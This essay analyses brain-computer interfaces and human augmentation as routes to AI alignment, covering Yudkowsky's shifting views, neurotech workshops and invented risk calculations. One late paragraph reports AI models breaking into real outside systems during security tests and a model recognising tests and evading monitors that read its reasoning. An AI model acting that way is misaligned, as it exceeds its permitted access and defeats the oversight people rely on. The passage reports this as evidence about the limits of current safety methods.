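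But big training runs also need chips, electricity and money, which engineers can't produce just by being smarter. The sequel therefore predicts that greater intelligence would help most with speculative AI research, which needs few resources and is hard to regulate. Large projects would benefit indirectly, by hiring the smartest people.

The size of the increase in intelligence also matters. The sequel argues that alignment benefits mainly from a few people of extraordinary ability, while AI research also benefits from many people who are only somewhat smarter. The electronics most likely to work within fifteen years would produce the smaller gains, such as fewer lapses of attention or more productive hours. This counts against the near-term electronic route in particular, because the extra hours would speed up the testing of existing ideas but might do little for the hardest philosophical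 problems in alignment.

Benson-Tilsen's general reply to these objections is that if society makes extra intelligence dangerous, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it may take more intelligence. This is a good reason to want wiser institutions, but it doesn't address timing. If augmentation speeds up AI within five years but takes fifty to repair institutions, the harm will come before the repair.

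### Ability without morality

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a related worry in 2008, before most people took AI risk seriously. They argued that drugs, implants or genetic changes that improved thinking would speed up science, including the science of weapons. As such weapons became easier to make, more people would be able to cause a catastrophe, and a single person who wanted to would be enough. They concluded that this was a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it came with an extensive improvement in people's moral character, which they thought was probably a long way off. They granted that there were also reasons in favour, and didn't try to decide which side was stronger.

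Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has an independent chance *p* of doing so. With *n* such people, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people and 63 per cent with a million. Average morality hardly matters in this calculation, because one murderer is enough, however decent the other 999,999 people are, unless they can stop him. The formula leaves out their defences, though greater intelligence might help them detect weapons, develop vaccines or catch the murderer in time.

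Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that holding back cognitive enhancement could prevent safe moral enhancement, which would itself need scientific advances. John Harris argued in 2011 that much wrongdoing comes from prejudice and false beliefs, so improving how people think is one way to improve how they behave. He also objected that directly altering people's moral feelings would threaten their freedom to choose between right and wrong.

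Harris's first point is strongest when harm is done by mistake. AI may be such a case, since most of the people building it don't want to kill anyone, and better reasoning could show them what they were risking. The point is weaker when people already understand the danger but expect to profit from taking the risk, or believe a rival will build the AI if they don't. These people need to be able to trust each other, and higher intelligence doesn't guarantee that.

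The sequel raises a version of this worry that doesn't require malice. It compares augmented humans to a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. The comparison seems apt for technology developed under competitive pressure, although adults with high IQs have more self-control than toddlers. It is unclear how much more wisdom would come with more intelligence, partly because no standard test measures wisdom the way IQ tests measure reasoning.

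Electronics might eventually enable moral enhancement too, since deep brain stimulation can already affect restraint. But someone would have to decide which feelings were moral, and the device would need the kind of write access that could let outsiders control its user.

### If the first users work for AI companies

The first of Benson-Tilsen's two essays says that amplification, if widely available, would help the well-meaning majority restrain a reckless minority. The sequel assumes open access throughout, partly because choosing recipients by their morals would be unworkable and unfair. Brain surgery can't be open to everyone at first, because trials have room for only dozens of people and surgeons are scarce, so somebody has to choose who goes first.

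Companies with an interest in AI may largely decide who gets implants. Musk controls an AI developer as well as Neuralink, and OpenAI has invested in Altman's Merge Labs. This doesn't show that either man plans to give implants to AI engineers. But an AI company would have a commercial reason to pay for its engineers' implants if they worked, and alignment researchers in universities and charities would be less able to afford them.

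A small early group could also make the same mistakes together. The sequel warns that its members might form a close community, stop correcting one another, and persuade everyone else to trust them with AI. AI companies could recruit much of the group at once. The sequel adds that people willing to use a risky enhancement may tend to be reckless or overconfident. This seems more likely of people who volunteer for elective brain surgery than of people who take a pill.

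Electronics would enhance adults who already have careers. Parents, teachers and public debate could influence what a genetically enhanced child chose to work on, but an engineer with an implant would probably go back to the same job. Some of Benson-Tilsen's hopes depend on the slower genetic route, such as a healthier society in which fewer gifted children feel isolated and drawn to AI. Implants could fulfill others quickly. For example, a leading AI researcher who became smarter and then resigned in alarm might have more influence than many enhanced children born too late to affect AI's development.

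The effect could also be too small to matter much either way. If implants made a thousand AI researchers each a fifth more productive, the field would gain the equivalent of 200 extra researchers, and AI companies could simply hire that many. Electronic augmentation would become strategically important only if the gains were larger or far more people used it, and its effect on safety would then depend heavily on who those people were.

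### Would the engineering itself help to build AI?

Connecting brains to computers could speed up AI even if no user worked on AI, because the research it requires might reveal how to build better computers. For example, anyone designing a device to upload skills would need to know what the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls the brain's data format.

The designers would probably understand part of the format years before they understood all of it. Using that partial knowledge in a healthy person would be dangerous, because a mistake could damage the brain. An AI developer could try the same idea in software and keep only what worked. So AI might benefit from each discovery before any human did.

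Some critics make the stronger claim that silicon able to do useful thinking for a brain could also think without one. Bostrom similarly objects that an implant able to interpret extra data would amount to a human-level AI. This argument is convincing for a co-processor that reasons independently and sends its conclusions to the user. It doesn't apply to electrodes that carry signals from one part of a brain to another, because the hardware does no thinking. A device that detects lapses in attention also contains little that an AI company would want.

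Simulated cortex falls between these cases. *Research direction*, which proposes training a network to predict and write neural activity, suggests that this might not require technology sufficient to create AGI. That could be true at the start, when the network depends on the living brain for most of its thinking. But the proposal also describes gradually uploading the person, and by the end the network would think without a brain. The spillover therefore seems greatest in the proposals that promise the largest gains.

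AI has advanced very quickly with little help from detailed knowledge of the brain, so one more discovery in neuroscience might change little. But brains have some advantages that AI developers would like to copy. For example, a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. If BCI research uncovered the learning rule responsible, AI training could become much cheaper, and governments would find it harder to control AI by restricting access to chips.

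Secrecy might limit the damage, but participants in a January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment doubted that it would always be possible, because investors would want access to what they had funded and others might make the same discovery independently. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a technology that advances AI capabilities more than alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach. This rule is sensible, but nobody yet knows how to apply it to neurotechnology.

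### Using brain data to align AI

The workshop aimed mainly to find ways neurotechnology might help. In two hours, 16 researchers and specialists sorted their ideas into six groups: extracting human knowledge with BCIs, enhancing humans, understanding how humans form values, "cyborgism" (blending human and AI thinking), whole brain emulation, and using brain signals to reward an AI for good behaviour. Smaller teams then ranked the groups by feasibility, development time, cost and likely effect on alignment.

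They ranked the approaches they expected to help most as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The exception was cyborgism, which they also ranked as difficult and slow but expected to help less. No one joined the team assigned to rank costs, so the organisers quickly did it themselves. The rankings come from a short conversation among people already interested in neurotechnology, and the cost rankings deserve hardly any weight.

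Foresight Institute's *BCIs for AI Alignment* (2023) lists limited access to human data, too little funding, and a lack of testable hypotheses as obstacles. It proposes pursuing several approaches at once and choosing among them with upper confidence bounds, a rule that favours options that have done well or that nobody has tried much. The programme of Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included talks on mapping the brain's wiring and on whole brain emulation.

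*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful assessment, and examines eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One, which builds on an idea of Robert Long's, is to train AI on brain recordings as well as human behaviour. An AI trained only on behaviour may find a shortcut that gives the right answers in familiar situations but fails in new ones. Recordings that show how a person reached a judgement might prevent this. For example, developers might train a language model to produce hidden "brain tokens", which predict a person's neural activity, before it writes an answer.

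Some early results from training AI models on brain scans are encouraging. After one team further trained three families of speech models on scans of people listening to stories, the models relied less on the raw sound and got better at tasks that required understanding meaning. But another team found no benefit from training language models on scans of people making moral decisions, possibly because it had too little data. Mineault and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody had clearly shown a benefit directly relevant to AI safety.

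Since then, MIT Media Lab researchers have released open-source software that gives an AI agent information about its user's brain state, behaviour and emotions. This could make an assistant more responsive, but an agent that detects a user's anxiety may soothe it or exploit it.

### Does behaviour already reveal the same values?

Anyone proposing to collect brain data has to explain why behavioural data isn't enough. Behavioural data is cheap to collect, since companies can hire thousands of people online to compare answers or label images. It can also teach an AI something about how people think. In one study, which used no brain scans, researchers collected people's judgements of which images were most alike and used them to train a model that generated many more. Vision models trained on these generated judgements organised images more as humans do and coped better with unfamiliar ones.

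Mineault and colleagues compared how much information different methods can collect per second.

| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Talking | 39 |
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding speech | Up to 13.3 |
| Functional MRI | Decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

These figures come from very different experiments, so only large differences between them are meaningful. One kind of EEG reached almost 17 bits per second by detecting which flickering target a person was looking at, but this mostly measures where the eyes are pointing. A newer electrode film decoded images at 45 bits per second, but not yet in humans. Functional ultrasound has so far covered only a small part of the brain and could improve greatly.

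The comparison may even overstate the implants' usefulness for this purpose. A speech decoder recovers words the person was trying to say, and a healthy person could say them aloud. The recording would add information about values only if it contained something the person could not or would not report.

People can't fully explain how they avoid a car crash or sense that a stranger is untrustworthy, and they may conceal malice or flattery. Brain data could be worth collecting in such cases, if researchers could work out what the signals meant. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording a few people for tens or even hundreds of hours, perhaps while they play games that involve cooperation and deceit. That seems a better starting point than giving headsets to everyone, because it could show whether the data adds anything before anyone builds equipment that a government could use for surveillance.

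A deeper objection is that developers may already have enough information about human values. Language models are trained on extensive writing about what people love, fear and regret, and can describe it well. A system might understand all this and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster can understand honesty and still cheat. Better data would help only if training also made the AI pursue the values it learned about, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a very powerful system. Rewarding an AI for producing approval in human brains could make matters worse, as with the imagined implant that stimulated its user instead of helping.

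An AI that copies humans more closely also copies their faults. Mineault and colleagues want developers to select useful features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and leave out prejudice and cruelty. That would be safer than copying a whole mind, but it requires knowing which mechanisms produce which traits.

### Cyborgism without implants

In its narrower sense, cyborgism means a person working with a language model, without brain recordings. Its supporters developed the idea in 2023 to speed up alignment research without building autonomous AI agents. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text and have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A base model can produce a huge variety of ideas but tends to drift off topic, so the human sets the goal and steers the model toward it.

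In a program called Loom, for example, the model writes several continuations of a text, and the user picks one, edits it if necessary, and asks for more. The text grows into a tree of possible arguments, and the user can return to any earlier branch. Choosing one of eight continuations takes only three bits of information, but a long series of choices can steer the text almost anywhere. The user gradually learns how the model tends to respond and comes to treat it as an extension of their own thinking.

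Having people steer language models might help alignment research more than AI research, because alignment currently depends more on words and philosophy, while AI research relies more on experiments. But supporters worried that AI researchers would adopt any tool that worked, and that recordings of people steering a model would be ideal material for training an AI to steer itself. One early enthusiast spent about six months working intensively with GPT-3 and learned a lot about how language models behave, but reported little direct help with alignment research, because the model was too weak at the time.

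Models have become far more capable since then, but AI companies have mostly turned them into the agents that cyborgism was meant to avoid. On many research tasks, a person who chooses each step now only slows the work down. Human steering may still be worthwhile in alignment, where a fluent argument can be wrong in ways that no automatic test detects. Critics also doubt that the human does all the steering, since the model determines which continuations the user sees.

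Researchers can test this with a keyboard, without the risks of a brain implant. Loom's users can already pick a branch quickly enough. They spend most of their time reading the branches and deciding which is right, so an implant would help only if it improved their judgement.

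## Whether coupling should wait for a theory of alignment

Anyone can steer a language model from a keyboard today, but tighter coupling would take money, volunteers and a decision to go ahead. People who expect dangerous AI soon disagree about when to make that decision. One enthusiast for wearable devices, writing on an AI safety forum, thinks tight coupling is feasible soon but is less sure that anyone should attempt it. Sensors outside the skull have improved quickly, sound and flickering light can already change the brain's state, and a small group might make measurable progress within months, with much less cost and risk than surgery. But nobody knows whether the resulting hybrids would be "Friendly".

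The capital F in "Friendly" comes from Yudkowsky (2006), who used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI created with specified motivations and the knowledge needed to build one. A hybrid could have a friendly manner and still pursue goals that harmed everyone else.

The enthusiast would start a small exploratory project without a theory of alignment, because AI may arrive soon, but would think harder about safety before expanding the project or publishing its results. Others would not start until someone has such a theory.

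### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A strong coupled system is a new kind of mind.
2. Nobody can yet predict or verify the goals of such a mind.
3. If its goals turned out to be bad, the damage could be irreversible.
4. So nobody should build one before there is a mature theory of alignment.

A mature theory of alignment would let engineers predict, before they switch a mind on, what it will pursue, including in situations they have never tested.

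Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter on the risks of AI helps explain why a new kind of mind is a problem. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all humans have nearly the same mental machinery. He pictures the possible minds as a huge map on which humanity occupies one tiny circle. Outside the circle the method fails, but people keep using it without noticing. A coupled person would have a human face and voice, so friends, colleagues and designers would be especially likely to make this mistake. Extra wiring within the brain might move a person only just outside the circle, while an attached AI that reasoned for itself could move them far beyond it.

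Yudkowsky explains verification with the example of a bridge. An engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles without being able to predict how every possible structure would behave, because the engineer chooses a well-understood design and adds a safety margin. Nobody designed the brain, and nobody can fully read what training has put into a large neural network, so an engineer who joined the two would have very little to calculate with. But Yudkowsky also says that disaster comes from wrongly believing that a mind will be friendly, not from ignorance alone. A team that knew it couldn't verify a hybrid's goals might still go ahead with strict limits on what the hybrid could do.

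Irreversibility is the weakest premise for near-term devices. Today's brain devices don't act on their own or spread from person to person, and they reach users slowly. Deep brain stimulation took about 40 years to go from its first patients to routine use, including a pause of some 20 years before US regulators approved it. Surgeons first tried electrodes for hearing in 1957, and US regulators approved cochlear implants for adults in 1984. People could also stop a single hybrid with bad goals, since it would need sleep and the police could arrest it. The premise is much stronger if the electronic half can copy itself to other computers, or if the same software runs in millions of people.

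Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs two more assumptions: that a theory of AI alignment would apply to hybrids, and that the theory will arrive if people wait.

A theory of AI alignment might not apply to a human merged with electronics. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself by proving each change correct, much as engineers use proofs to check a chip with 155 million transistors. Nobody could write such a proof about a brain, which has no source code or specification. A theory of AI alignment might let engineers certify the electronic half of a hybrid without showing how that half would affect the person. Waiting for a guarantee about the whole system may therefore mean waiting for a theory of the brain as well, which could take far longer.

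### The case for augmenting first

Supporters of augmentation doubt that unenhanced humans will ever develop a theory of alignment. Yudkowsky argues in his finished chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), that the problems people face aren't scaled to their abilities. A medieval peasant could not have invented a cure for tuberculosis, however much depended on it. Humanity may likewise be clever enough to create enormous problems but not quite clever enough to solve them. Being fairly careful isn't enough either, because small risks add up. An extinction risk of one in a thousand each year gives even odds of extinction within about 700 years. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

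The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* applies this to alignment. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few observations, mostly by thinking, decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. So people can sometimes get a hard theory right without repeated failures to guide them, but very few have done so. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein could do it reliably.

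When someone asked Yudkowsky how augmented humans would solve alignment, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting unreliable things to work. He added that any group that still needed his hints should augment itself further. His answer is consistent, but it makes the plan hard to judge because nobody has a test for that level of competence. One possible test is to ask augmented volunteers to predict the results of difficult experiments and count how often they are confidently wrong.

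As tsvibt summarises the plan, Yudkowsky recommends amplification on the assumption that somebody has already delayed AI, even if the delay is unstable. Enthusiasts for implants tend to leave out this condition. According to the supplement, people who disagree about augmentation can still agree to shut down frontier AI development now and argue about the rest later. *We have to Upgrade*, by contrast, presents work on BCIs as one of the most neglected ways to make AI safe while the race continues.

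This condition removes much of the case for electronics, whose main attraction is speed. If governments stop AI for several decades, there is time for the more predictable genetic route. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that augmented researchers couldn't finish the alignment work in time if nobody stops AI. Electronics has a clear advantage only if AI slows down enough for implants to matter but not enough for edited embryos to grow up.

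### How Yudkowsky's position changed

In 2008 Yudkowsky was trying to build Friendly AI himself and was sceptical of augmentation. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a blog post that reprints part of his chapter, asks whether an augmentation scenario is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that nobody becomes attached to an option that doesn't exist. Its main example is whole brain emulation. A computer running an emulation would need far more computing power than the brain, because it would have to reproduce every accidental detail of biology that affects thinking. It seems to follow that AI developers would have hardware as powerful as a brain before anyone had an emulation.

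He did not claim with much confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation. He objected to people who assumed the opposite without argument. If someone found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, he wrote, "I may switch jobs." He ended the chapter by predicting that humanity would take the AI route and hoping that "mere fallible humans" could build Friendly AI.

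In January 2009 Yudkowsky was harsher about augmentation. He argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one may upset the rest. His example was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that shrinks the back of the cortex and mostly spares the front. Children with it are extremely sociable, often speak early and in complex sentences, and lack the usual fear of strangers, but many never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to the balance between brain areas. Frontal signals dominate even though the frontal cortex is no larger than normal. Adding electronics to one part of the brain might upset the balance similarly. Yudkowsky called augmenting humans instead of building AI a "desperate race against madness". He thought a failed AI would mostly just kill people, whereas failed upgrades might produce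 insane rulers with godlike power. But he granted that augmentation had some chance of succeeding by trial and error, while AI required exact knowledge.

By 2023 he had reversed the order. He said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that a sane planet would shut down AI and work on making people smarter. That approach, he said, had a chance of going right, unlike extremely smart AI. He has since summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". The Trajectory titled an interview with him *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

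His view of AI changed much more than his view of the brain. He lost his hope that unaided people could work out Friendly AI. The augmentation he recommends has also become more modest. In 2009 he was arguing against people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart, and in the 2025 supplement he recommends going a step or two beyond Einstein. A smaller change puts less strain on the balance between brain areas, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

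Yudkowsky accepts several routes, but electronics is a minor one. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists mostly work on selecting or editing genes. For adult enhancement, it lists an analysis of gene editing in the living brain and Benson-Tilsen's speculations about BCIs. In 2023 Yudkowsky also mentioned scanning and simulating brains, and separately suggested linking people in clusters of 64. He called human enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long shot.

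One of his long shots is less drastic than any implant. A person would lie in a brain scanner while software checked for signs of rationalising, meaning reasoning backwards from a conclusion the person wants to be true. A light would come on whenever the software detected these signs, and the person would gradually learn to stop. This needs no stimulation beyond the light, and it targets self-deception, the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares most want augmentation to cure. But someone would first have to find out what rationalising looks like in a brain scan.

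### Could AI do the research instead?

Critics of "back off and augment" say it resembles AI companies' existing plan to hand alignment to a smarter researcher. The companies' researcher is an AI, which they can inspect, copy, restart and confine in ways that would be wrong to use on a person. On this view, anyone who would trust a person with an IQ of 300 and ordinary human ambitions should be less frightened of AI.

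Defenders of augmentation reply that making caring people smarter is a different problem from making a capable AI care about others. That is a good answer for modest genetic changes, but a poor one for a person coupled to a reasoning AI, because the AI would have to care about others too.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to doubt that AI can do the alignment work. An AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't solve would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

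The checking problem is serious, but how serious depends on the kind of research. AI has recently proved famous mathematical conjectures, and software can verify each step of a formal proof. People can also check whether an AI has found a bug in a monitoring system. They can't check in the same way whether a mind far more capable than any they have tested will keep its goals. AI that can do research therefore weakens the case for augmentation where results are easy to verify, but leaves it mostly intact for this last problem, which is the hardest. It also weakens the case by speeding up AI development, which makes any implant less likely to arrive in time to help.

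Shulman expects little from enhancement before AGI and suggests that it come afterwards, because advanced AGI could quickly develop technologies such as whole brain emulation. A commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal for more work on amplification, similarly proposes making AI safe first and then using it to enhance humans faster and more safely. In the meantime, augmentation would get a small share of funding as a hedge. This order looks best if early AGI is easy to align, since otherwise nobody will reach the enhancement stage.

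No mature theory of alignment exists in late 2026. AI companies train their models to behave well, test them and monitor what they do. These methods catch many problems but can't predict them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Tests may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Attaching an AI to a brain would therefore mean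 relying on methods that can't certify even a standalone AI.

### The decision in numbers

Extending the earlier test of whether coupling lowers the total risk, again with invented numbers, shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let *p* be the risk from AI without coupling, *q* the fraction by which working coupled systems would reduce it, and *h* the direct danger from those systems. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk with coupling is

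$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-q)\bigr)(1-h)$$

Suppose *p* is 0.20, *q* is 0.30 and *h* is 0.02. The risk from AI falls to 0.14, and the total is 1 − 0.86 × 0.98, or about 0.157. Coupling therefore lowers the total risk by 4.3 percentage points. It stops being worthwhile when

$$h > \frac{pq}{1-p+pq} = \frac{0.06}{0.86} \approx 0.07$$

This calculation takes for granted that coupled systems work and arrive in time. If they do, they could be three times as dangerous as assumed and still be worth building. But if the chance that they work and arrive in time is only 5 per cent, and failure does no harm, the expected gain is 5 per cent of 4.3 points, or about 0.2 points. The research would cancel this gain if it raised the risk from AI from 20 per cent to just over 20.2 per cent, for example by giving AI developers useful ideas about how brains learn.

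The table starts from the version with a 5 per cent chance of success and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected change in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.2 |
| Chance of success in time is 50%, not 5% | −2.1 |
| Risk from AI is 50%, not 20% | −0.7 |
| Coupling would cut the risk from AI by 60%, not 30% | −0.5 |
| Coupled systems carry no danger of their own | −0.3 |
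| Coupled systems carry a 10% danger, not 2% | +0.1 |
| Research on coupling adds one point to the risk from AI | +0.8 |
| Coupled systems are just as dangerous if they come too late to help | +1.3 |

Making coupled systems perfectly safe would improve the result by less than a tenth of a point, because they probably won't exist in time. The result depends much more on the engineering schedule, how much the research helps AI developers, and whether systems that arrive too late to help are still dangerous. People who argue only about whether hybrids would keep human goals are therefore focusing on a question that matters fairly little at present.

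It would matter much more if coupling became likely to work. If the chance of success were 50 per cent, raising the danger from 2 to 10 per cent would turn a fall of 2.1 points into a rise of 1.3. So the case for waiting gets stronger as engineers get closer to building something powerful.

Delay also carries risk. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong amplification in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. The guess concerns genetic methods, but it gives a sense of scale. It would be about right if humanity faced a risk of 0.1 per cent a year until smarter people found a way out. Suppose that ten years of safety work on coupled systems would cut their danger from 2 per cent to 0.5. Waiting would then remove up to 1.5 points of risk and add one, so it would be worthwhile. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, ten years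 would add nearly ten points, and waiting would be a mistake. A halt to AI would therefore make waiting much safer, as long as the halt held.

### Going ahead in part

Engineers could also build some devices now and hold others back. The most common suggestion is to allow read access before write access, which would stop an AI from stimulating its user's brain directly.

But a device that only reads the brain can still affect it through the user's eyes and ears. The enthusiast for worn devices has designed a system in which brain readings would adjust light and sound. The same person once had a seizure after using flashing-light glasses with open eyes, against the instructions. A rule that allowed read access would therefore have to cover both the sensors and what the software does with their readings. It would also not stop governments from using the readings to detect disloyalty.

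Making small gains before large ones would give other people time to notice problems, but success with small steps doesn't prove that the next one is safe. In 2009 Yudkowsky warned that the brain might tolerate five changes and fail at the sixth because the earlier ones had used up its tolerance. If small gains help AI research more than alignment, even a cautious programme could raise the risk for years before reducing it.

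Being able to remove a device limits the damage only if somebody notices it, and users may miss a gradual change in their own goals. Some kinds of madness might also take time to appear. Someone other than the user should therefore be able to order a pause. That person would need enough power to overrule the user, and a government or employer could abuse that power. Headsets reduce this problem, because an outsider could insist that the user take the device off without having technical control over it.

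Starting with medical use has the strongest ethical case. Patients have a clear benefit to weigh against the risk, and regulators already supervise trials. It also slows development without requiring a special treaty. But small trials can miss rare changes in character. Neuralink had 26 participants by June 2026. If researchers had checked all 26 for some harmful change in values and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Medical trials also can't show what happens to people who become much smarter than anyone else, because no patient has.

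A more ambitious approach is "differential neurotechnology development", which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing brain technologies before others. A 2022 proposal estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year developing brain technologies other than drugs, almost none of it with this stated goal. It suggested forecasting studies and a shared pool of patents, each for under $100,000, along with open-source software, help recruiting trial volunteers, and research organisations that would cost tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

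According to the proposal, technologies then in clinical trials would take about 30 years, on average, to have large effects. Its estimate for some to become useful for AI safety, given a concerted effort, was 10 to 20 years, because a brain scanner that helped an AI learn people's moral judgements would need only a few users. Even the earliest date, 2032, is late if AI keeps improving at its present rate.

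It is also hard to know in advance which technologies are beneficial. Even a device that made people more empathetic might make a society too tolerant of dangerous behaviour. One that raised its users' earnings while slightly dulling their empathy would probably sell well. In 2022 Neuralink was the most prominent effort claiming to reduce risk in this way, and people disagree about whether its plan would help. The principle is more useful for ruling technologies out. For coupled systems, it would mean favouring devices that do no reasoning of their own and delaying any that give a reasoning AI write access to the brain.

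Investors have not put the safer devices first, since Merge Labs raised $250 million to connect brains more closely with AI. Foresight Institute's workshops and UNESCO's advice on mental privacy don't commit anyone to that order.
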